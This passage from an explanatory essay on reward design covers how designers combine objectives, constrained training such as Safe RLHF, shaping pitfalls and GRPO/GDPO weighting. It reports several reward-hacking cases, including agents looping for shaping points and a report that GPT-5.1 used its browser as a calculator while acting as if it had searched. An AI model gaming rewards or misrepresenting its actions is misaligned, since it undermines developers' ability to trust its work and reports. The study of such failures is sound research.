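Every rule except equal weights selects B when applied to each program, but all five rank alternating above B when applied to averages. Whether a rule is applied to each program or to averages therefore matters more here than which of the four non-linear rules is used.

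Maximin has no weights, but the designer has to put the objectives on a common scale, and a scaling error acts like a wrong weight. Suppose the developers record safety out of 5 instead of 10, so that C scores (0, 5). The mix that makes the lower average score as high as possible then uses A only a third of the time instead of half, although the programs haven't changed. Maximin also counts only the lowest score, so (4, 10) ranks the same as (4, 4).

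When the utility applies to averages, maximin is closely related to a weighted sum. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recasts it as a search for the weights that minimise the best weighted score any policy can reach. In the example, the best score is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5, the maximin value. The search is manageable because the best score is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At w = 0.5, however, A and C tie, and the designer still has to work out how to mix them.

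The Nash rule solves the problem of scale, because recording safety out of 5 instead of 10 halves every policy's product and leaves their order the same. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention this as a reason to use the rule to balance the interests of different people. But the rule needs a meaningful zero. If the developers add 10 to every score, A becomes (20, 10) with a product of 200 and B becomes (14, 14) with a product of 196, so A beats B even program by program. This is awkward for reward models that learn only from comparisons, because adding a constant to all their scores leaves every comparison unchanged.

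With the generalised Gini rule, the designer has to choose how much more the lower score counts. In the example, the lower score's share of the weight must exceed 0.6, or A will beat B. With the variance penalty, the designer has to choose a strength, and B wins at any value above 0.04. Too high a strength can reject a better policy. At 0.5, a policy scoring (4, 9) gets about 3.4 and loses to B, although it is just as correct as B and much safer.

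When these rules apply to whole episodes, the agent again needs a record of the rewards it has collected. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* gives an example with maximin. The first step gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If it knows its running total, it can choose the reward it lacks and always finish with (4, 4), for a maximin score of 4. Without the total, it chooses wrongly half the time, scores 0 in those episodes because one objective gets nothing, and averages 2.

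The agent can keep that total after release only if it continues to receive rewards. These are easy to supply in a video game or online trading, but not for a robot whose training rewards came from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that its workplace lacks. A learned reward model could replace them, but in this example it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), from which the agent cannot tell which objective is short. If another route always gives (3, 3), an agent that has only the reward model should take it. Developers who know that the real rewards will be missing after release should therefore train the agent with the reward model from the start.

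The agent does not need the running total of its rewards if its environment is fully deterministic, or if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode. The second condition holds for a language model that developers score once per response. An agent that collects rewards throughout a long task may still need the total.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. The designer supplies an order but no weights. If safety comes first, the rule selects C, whose programs do not work, and if correctness comes first, it selects A.

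Ranking the objectives in the wrong order can therefore sacrifice the other objective entirely, and even the right order can give absurd results. With safety first, a policy that scores 10 on safety and 0 on the other objective beats one that scores 9.99 on safety and 10 on the other. Scores from a learned reward model hardly ever tie exactly, so the second objective would have almost no influence on training.

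One remedy is a threshold, above which further gains on the first objective no longer count. Suppose safety comes first, but a score of 4 is enough. If programs are judged individually, B and C both pass, and B wins because it is more correct. If they are judged on average scores, the best result comes from using A 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent, which scores (6, 4). The threshold turns the safety objective into a constraint, and the designer now has to choose its level as well as the order of the objectives.

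### Constraints and their multipliers

A constraint separates what the system should maximise from what it only has to do well enough. In the example, the developers maximise average correctness on condition that average safety is at least 4. To solve such a problem, training usually adds the constraint to the reward with a multiplier λ, named after the mathematician Lagrange:

L = correctness + λ × (safety − 4).

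For any given λ this is a weighted sum. A is worth 10 − 4λ and C is worth 6λ, so A is better when λ is below 1, C is better when λ is above 1, and they tie at 1. B is always worth 4 and is never the best option. The solution is the 60/40 mix of A and C, with λ = 1. The multiplier is the rate at which correctness is traded for safety. Lowering the safety requirement by one point, from 4 to 3, would change the best mix to 70/30 and raise correctness by one point, from 6 to 7.

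The developers do not have to know this price in advance. After each round of training they measure safety and update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (4 − safety)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls while the policy has safety to spare. Take η = 0.05 and start at λ = 0.05. The best policy is A, with a safety score of 0, so λ rises by 0.2 a round until it reaches 1.05. C then becomes the best policy, with a safety score of 10, and λ falls by 0.3 to 0.75. From there it repeats the cycle 0.75, 0.95, 1.15, 0.85, 1.05. The best policy is A in three of every five rounds and C in the other two, which is the 60/40 mix.

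The average over the rounds is right, but the policy in any one round is either A or C, so developers who stop training and release the latest version get one of those extremes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in some constrained problems no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy, and that the usual multiplier method fails there too. Their solution is to let the policy observe the multiplier and to keep updating it while the system is in use, which again requires measuring the constrained objective after release.

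Language-model training normally softens these jumps with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty favours gradual shifts in the probabilities of different responses over a switch from one extreme to the other. Swings can still occur, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a method for making the final policy itself converge in this setting.

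The multiplier λ can also lag behind the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that training only partly adapts the policy before each update to λ, so λ may drift from its best value even if it started there. The paper treats the update as a control problem and uses PID control, a standard engineering method that adjusts λ based on the current gap between the policy's behaviour and the limit, past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing.

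The designer supplies a limit in the objective's own units, which is usually easier to discuss than a weight, but a bad limit still gives a bad policy. If the developers require a safety score of 0, λ falls to zero and training produces A. If they require 10, only C qualifies. If they require 11, no policy qualifies and λ keeps rising for ever.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment on the last case, in which a simulated agent was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing until learning broke down and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable, but the requirement remained impossible to meet. A multiplier that never settles is therefore a useful warning to reviewers that no policy may be able to satisfy the specification.

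The same researchers wrote each requirement as a yes-or-no event with a limit on how often it may happen, so a limit of 1 percent means the event may happen at most 1 percent of the time. When they imposed several limits at once, they also made success at the task a constraint, and the agent then met all of them. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes this further for robots by setting the ordinary reward to zero and expressing the whole task as constraints, so that training finds all the relative weights. But Roy's 2024 thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the work on behaviour specification, concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

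### Safe RLHF and what followed

The best-known use of a multiplier in language-model training is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to train a helpful but harmless model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could then rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

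Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent on a single overall preference. The researchers used the two sets of rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model's output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

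They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every response, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where the constant d sets how strict the limit is. They updated the multiplier by

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d),

using a moving average of recent costs. The logarithm keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.22.

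The researchers applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. The constraint contributed to these gains, but so did a change in the training data. From the second round on, the researchers attacked their own model to find prompts that produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the data.

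Their comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. They trained models on reward − ν × cost with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the two lowest values and the three highest improved one objective but worsened the other, while 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Since a multiplier is itself a weight, some untested fixed value might have done nearly as well, but with the multiplier the developers did not have to find that value.

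A limit on the average cost can still allow dangerous responses. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Very cautious answers can offset a dangerous one, just as C's secure programs offset A's insecure ones. This can happen even with a deterministic model, because it can behave safely on one kind of prompt and harmfully on another.

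Later researchers have worked on this and other weaknesses:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a test that the model must pass with high probability.
- RAD, a 2026 method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This comes closer to what a developer worried about rare, very harmful responses would want.
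- SafeDPO, which the same paper describes, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the preference data.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original multiplier update and applies it to models that handle both images and text.

The choice of limit still matters in this newer work. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier rose when the model's cost was above the limit and fell when it was below, as intended. Raising the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. The method produced the balance set by the limit, but people still had to decide whether that balance was right.

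### Stopping before a proxy fails

Safe RLHF trains a model to score as high on helpfulness as the constraint allows. But the score is only a proxy, and pushing it too high can make the model less helpful. To address this, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the score beyond which each reward model stops being a good guide to quality. They then used constraints to train the language model to reach that score but not exceed it.

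The multipliers then act as weights that change during training. While a reward model's score is below its target, its multiplier is positive, so raising the score increases the total. To hold the score at the target, the multiplier must also be able to turn negative, so that overshooting lowers the total. A fixed positive weight would keep rewarding increases after they had stopped helping.

The designer has to find the targets, which requires a better measure of quality than the reward models themselves. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this when adapting the method for comparison with its own. It trained policies to maximise a reward model without any KL penalty, plotted the results against a more trusted "gold" model, repeated this several times and used the most conservative turning point as the target. If the target is too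 high, the model starts exploiting the reward model before reaching it, and if it is too low, the model stops improving too soon. Moskovitz and colleagues also offered a version that searches for the targets during a single training run, which saves computation but still depends on a trustworthy evaluation.

### Choosing the balance after training

Developers can also put off choosing weights by training several policies that balance the objectives differently, then letting people choose after seeing how each behaves. Hayes and colleagues recommend this when nobody can state the right trade-off in advance, or when several groups have to agree on it, as with a reservoir that serves farmers, a power station and people living on the shore. This approach suits a review gate well because reviewers can compare actual results instead of guessing what a weight of 0.3 will do. However, training many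 large models is expensive.

Rame and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, rewarded soups, which Vamplew and colleagues describe in their 2024 overview. Developers make a copy of a pretrained model for each objective, train each copy on that objective alone, and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the neural network:

θ = (1 − a) × θ₁ + a × θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two trained copies, and *a* sets the balance between them. Changing *a* gives a new model almost at once, without further training.

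A model that alternates between A and C gives every user one extreme or the other, whereas a model halfway between them in its parameters is a new policy. Its individual programs might be balanced like B's, or better, or worse, so developers have to test each value of a that they mean to use. A wrong value is easier to correct than a wrong reward, because each copy trains on one imperfect reward with no other term to restrain it, and averaging can carry that reward's faults into the final model.

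Vamplew and colleagues thought the method might handle many objectives, since most multi-objective algorithms at the time were efficient with only a few. Other researchers in 2024 trained a single model that takes the desired weights as an input. More recently, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* moved the trade-off between reward and cost to when the model generates its response, without changing the model's parameters.

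### Many principles, and rubrics

The choice of rule for combining rewards can decide the outcome when there are only two objectives, but it may matter less when there are a dozen that overlap. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, divided human preferences into 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons. These models scored the responses of the language model being trained, and one of seven rules combined the scores. The rules included a weighted sum, maximin, the Nash rule, the median and a penalty for disagreement.

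Human judges preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to one trained on a single preference model. But when GPT-4-Turbo compared models trained under the different rules, Williams could not distinguish the results from noise.

One plausible explanation is that the principles seldom conflicted as sharply as correctness and safety do in the example. If responses that are good on one principle tend to be good on the others, most rules will rank them in much the same order. The comparison of trained models also used only GPT-2-medium, which was small and old even in 2024, so it is weak evidence about much more intensive training of a strong model. In tests from 2026, several such rules collapsed during training.

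Williams set the weights of the weighted sum by fitting them to a set of human choices. The principle against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, received a negative weight because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic responses. A single preference model would have hidden that tendency in its overall score. Separate models also let a developer see the negative weight and change it without collecting new data.

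Since 2025 developers have also made wide use of rubrics, which go further in the same direction by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. Another model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the response earns:

score = (points for criteria met) ÷ (points for all criteria).

Suppose a rubric for a programming task gives 5 points for passing the tests, 4 for keeping passwords hidden, 3 for handling empty input and 1 for clear comments. A program that exposes passwords but meets the other criteria earns 9 of the 13 points, the same as a program that passes the tests and hides passwords but fails the other two criteria. A rubric scored this way is still a weighted sum, so handling empty input and writing clear comments can make up for exposing passwords.

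Developers who find that unacceptable can make the password criterion a veto, so that failing it sets the score to zero. This in effect constrains every response, whereas Safe RLHF limits only the average. Some developers also give credit for secondary terms only when the response succeeds at the main task. A veto depends heavily on accurate marking, though, because one mistake can remove the reward for a good answer or let a dangerous one through.

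With rubrics, the designer writes criteria and points for every prompt instead of setting a few weights. If a criterion is left out, the model earns nothing for meeting it, just as with an attribute missing from any other reward. Reviewers can at least read a rubric line by line, unlike a learned score, but a large training run may use thousands of rubrics.

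## Why do designers choose the wrong terms and weights?

Suppose the designers of a self-driving car give it 10 points for completing a trip, deduct 50 for a crash and give 0 for staying parked. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order, and the penalty looks severe. But if the car completes a share p of its trips and crashes on the rest, its average score is

10p − 50(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p exceeds 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked as long as more than five trips in six succeed. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, uses the same numbers. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so it beats a parked car, though few people would ride in it.

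The value of p at which driving and parking tie is called an indifference point. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, turn it into a distance by assuming that each crash happens halfway through a trip:

distance per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

The term p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, which is 5 in the example, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. The reward therefore allows one collision every 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 km if trips are 10 km long. Designers can also calculate the penalty from the distance they want between collisions. If they want at least 2,000 km, the car has to complete 199.5 trips per crash, so the crash penalty must be 1,995 points instead of 50. Most people would find it easier to say what distance is acceptable than to guess that penalty.

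### Nineteen rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published research. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores of a trip that succeeds, a trip that crashes halfway and a car that never sets out.

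Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash above staying parked. One of them, from the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, gave a point for each metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, a parked car scores 0 and a car that arrives scores about 1,003. A car that could drive perfectly would therefore still score highest by arriving. The fault matters when driving carries an unavoidable risk of crashing and the choice is whether to drive at all.

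The two remaining rewards ranked the outcomes correctly but allowed far too much risk. One, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision. A car that waits until time runs out scores −1, a successful crossing scores 0.8 and a crash scores about −10.1. Success is 1.8 points better than waiting and a crash is 9.1 points worse, so crossing scores better than waiting if the car makes more than about five successful crossings per crash, a threshold much like the one in the opening example. As each crossing is about 20 metres long, that threshold amounts to a collision every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards required about 1 km between collisions, and the researchers estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times that distance.

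These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing video game, to which real-world standards do not apply. Low penalties also have a practical use in training, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers write down the true penalty first, begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves.

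The indifference test is one of eight checks they propose. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for how to drive, not for results, with no evidence that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely separated it from the true reward |
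| 2. Preference order | A worse trip outscores a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows too many crashes | None of 9 rewards was strict enough |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained system earns points by unwanted behaviour | No blatant cases; one racing car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores something people care about | All 10 rewards |
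| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until training works | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task's definition | 9 of 10 papers |

The finding on missing attributes depends on what one thinks a driving reward should include. Knox and colleagues listed progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects outside the vehicle. Most of the ten rewards covered little beyond the first three.

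Adding a missing term can be difficult. If a designer scores a taxi's progress by the obvious measure, the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the cancellations. Breaking the law is even harder to score because its penalties include fines, lost time and imprisonment, which have no common unit.

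A redundant attribute makes an outcome count for more than its weight suggests. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car. Deleting either would lose something, because collisions also injure people and repair bills also reflect rough driving. Designers can fix this by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs because the repair-cost penalty already covers them. The coding assistant's reward would have the same fault if its correctness tests included security tests and a separate safety term scored the same flaws.

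Knox and colleagues also consider measuring every term in money, so that designers can add the terms without weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million per statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 when weighing small risks of death against costs. Like weights, prices determine how much each term counts, but people outside the project can check them.

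### When hints change the goal

Designers are tempted to use reward shaping, which adds hints to speed up learning, in driving because much of the real reward arrives at the end of a trip, when it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions earned it. They therefore reward good habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A term for fuel can conflict with safety too, but with the right weights that trade-off is worth making because people want to save fuel, whereas nobody wants a car to stay in the centre of its lane for its own sake.

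*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known shaping failures to added rewards that were not potential-based. In lecture slides with the same title, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point every two moves for ever by riding back and forth, whereas it stops earning points once it reaches the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle meant to ride to a goal circled its starting point instead, because the researchers had rewarded it for approaching the goal but had not penalised it for riding away.

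The potential-based form gives each position s a potential, Φ(s), and rewards only changes in potential:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next position and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now costs 3 extra, so a loop earns nothing from the hints. Every route from the first position to the goal collects exactly 9 points of hints, including any detours, so the hints cannot make one route better than another. More generally, they lower the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action remains the best.

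*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that isn't potential-based may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the whole reward. In 2003 Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based hints have the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates of what its actions are worth, so they change where learning starts without changing what counts as success.

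Knox warns that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions. One is that the learner keeps a separate value for each state, which a neural network does not do. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the results depended much less on the scale of the hints than they did with ordinary hints. Because potential-based hints don't change which policy is best under the original reward, they don't correct mistakes in that reward.

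### Trial and error

Designers commonly write a reward, train a system on it, watch what happens, adjust the reward and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox and colleagues accept the method for tuning hints that designers keep separate from the true reward, and when watching the system teaches designers something about what they want. Otherwise it tends to fit the reward to one training set-up.

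Booth and colleagues tested the method by giving 30 people from four American research universities an hour to train an agent in a small simulated grid. More than half were doctoral students, and all had taken a thorough course in reinforcement learning or used it in research. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

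The designers could have used the true measure, one point for each step without hunger, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. All but one added hints anyway. The best policy under the final reward was the right one for 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, failed to encode the task.

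Many participants also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward produced about 138,000 steps without hunger during training with one of these algorithms, while their submitted reward produced about 1,000.

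An experiment by Booth and colleagues suggests that designers can easily choose the wrong weights because weights that work well in one training run may do badly in the next, even if the task has not changed. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. In a comparison of algorithms, one reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

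The failures to encode the task had a different cause. While designing their rewards, 83 percent of participants judged how good each state was on its own, although the agent maximises its total reward. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking of states seems sensible.

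Under this reward, the agent can earn more by drinking continuously than by going to eat. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent manages ten meals before it becomes thirsty again. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the walk back, a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for those 28 steps earns 8.4. An agent that only drinks never eats, so its true score is zero. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, since it would then stay at the water, yet submitted a reward with the same fault in the harder layouts.

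### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Drinking in the grid is useful only because it allows the agent to eat. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied how much harm can result from treating such a means as an end. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state that gives no reward. If it keeps trying to leave, it eventually reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward, and then return to the ordinary state.

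Suppose the wait averages 15 steps and the goal is worth 20 points. A full round then takes 17 steps and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy reward gives 2 points for the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. A full round earns 22 proxy points, or about 1.3 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and loses 1 point per step by the true reward, the worst result possible. If the wait averaged 100 steps, a proxy reward of just 0.2 for the intermediate state would trap the agent.

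The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot reach the valuable state often, but can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful only as a step towards the valuable one. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for this small environment and say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real environments.

A learned reward can contain the same mistake even if no designer adds hints. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Similarly, people comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that seems to be leading to something good, but the standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that they judge only what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people compare single steps by where they seem to lead, the fitted reward counts the future rewards they expect as if the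 agent had already earned them. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to get a key, but stayed on the top rung.

The language model GPT-5.1 may be a recent case. According to a passage from OpenAI that Jayjader quotes in a forum comment, a training bug rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tool, and it began using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

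### Why a correct term may need a smaller weight

Even when a term measures something people want for its own sake, designers may do better to give it less weight than its value would suggest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached this conclusion about employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests didn't measure.

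If one task can be measured and the other cannot, and measurement error is left aside, their model gives the best incentive for the measured task as

incentive = B₁ − k × B₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the incentive adds to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills, the measured task, is worth 10, an extra hour on curiosity is worth 8, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from curiosity. The best incentive for basic skills is then 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, which is less than the 10 that the extra hour is worth.

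In the extreme case, workers can move effort freely between the tasks, and any bonus for the measured task draws all their effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This requires workers who will put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. The effect also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, k is negative and the best incentive is more than 10.

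A weight can therefore pass the indifference test and still be too high, because the test covers only the outcomes in the reward. A strong reward for code that passes its tests could make the code less readable, even if the designers had valued correctness accurately. The user-feedback signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training may have been a measurable term that crowded out others. Better measurement allows stronger incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home remodelling.

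### What carries over to language models

The driving papers date from 2017 to 2020, the grid has at most 36 squares, and the economic model is about people with limited time and attention. This evidence cannot show how often today's language-model developers choose bad weights, or how much damage results. A language model's good qualities may also reinforce one another more than a teacher's tasks do, because better reasoning can make code both more correct and safer.

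For any reward, developers can calculate before training begins when two behaviours would earn the same expected score. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

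The mistake of judging each step alone matters less when developers score a response only once, because there are no step rewards to add up. It matters more for agents that receive rewards throughout a long task. The overfitting results are a reason to recheck weights after changing the model or the training method, though developers should not expect the correlations from a small grid to hold for a large language model.

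Learned rewards pose a further problem because their weights are not written down. Knox and colleagues say that nearly all their checks still apply, since people can score examples with a reward model and compare the scores with their own judgement. They found no research on measuring how well a reward matches people's interests, although a metric now exists to help people choose between rewards.

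The gap between two scores can also mislead, because the standard method sets it by how consistently people prefer one response to the other, not by how much the difference matters to them. If 95 percent of raters prefer the response without a spelling mistake, the gap is about 2.9 points. If only 60 percent prefer the secure program to the insecure one, because the flaw is hard to see, the gap is about 0.4. The reward model then gives the spelling mistake about seven times the weight of the security flaw, although no one chose that weighting.

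## What happens to the weights during training?

Training often applies different weights from the ones designers write into a reward. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can cancel a weight. Suppose developers train a coding assistant on 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, where each term is 1 or 0. The model writes four programs for a hard task. All four fail the tests, but two are short. The scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the brevity weight were 0.9, the scores would be 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, but the advantages would be the same.

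The weights matter again once one program passes. Suppose the first program passes but is long, the next two are short but fail, and the fourth is long and fails. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the advantages are about 1.7, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.8, so training reinforces only the program that passes. With the weights swapped, the advantages are about −0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and −1.1, so training discourages the program that passes.

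A low brevity weight therefore protects correctness only on tasks that the model already sometimes solves. If each program has a 5 percent chance of passing, a group of eight contains no passing program about 66 percent of the time. If the programs in such a group differ in length, the model can learn only brevity from them, and the low weight does not weaken that learning.

### Normalising each term first

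Adding the terms before normalising them also hides differences between responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards, making the totals 0 and 2, or if the totals are 1 and 2.

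Their method, which the chip company NVIDIA released in January 2026, is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It normalises each term within the group and only then applies the weights:

advantage = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

Here z₁ is the response's score on the first term minus the group's mean for that term, divided by the group's standard deviation for it. A last step normalises the results across the batch, meaning the responses to all the prompts in one training step. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 give −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2.

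GDPO also preserves the weight in the group of failing programs. Correctness is the same for all four, so it contributes nothing, and brevity contributes ±0.1 or ±0.9 depending on its weight. The last step rescales every group in the batch in the same way, so when brevity has a small weight, this group still has a small effect on the model compared with other prompts.

GDPO still loses some distinctions between responses. If every response earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, its two normalised scores are opposites, so they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues give such a group as an example where GDPO keeps a signal, but it does so only if the weights differ.

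GDPO generally did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call software tools in a set format, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2 percent with GRPO to 32.8 percent with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. The experiments also included Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also keeps the weights, but the model trained with it got the format right 0 percent of the time on this task.

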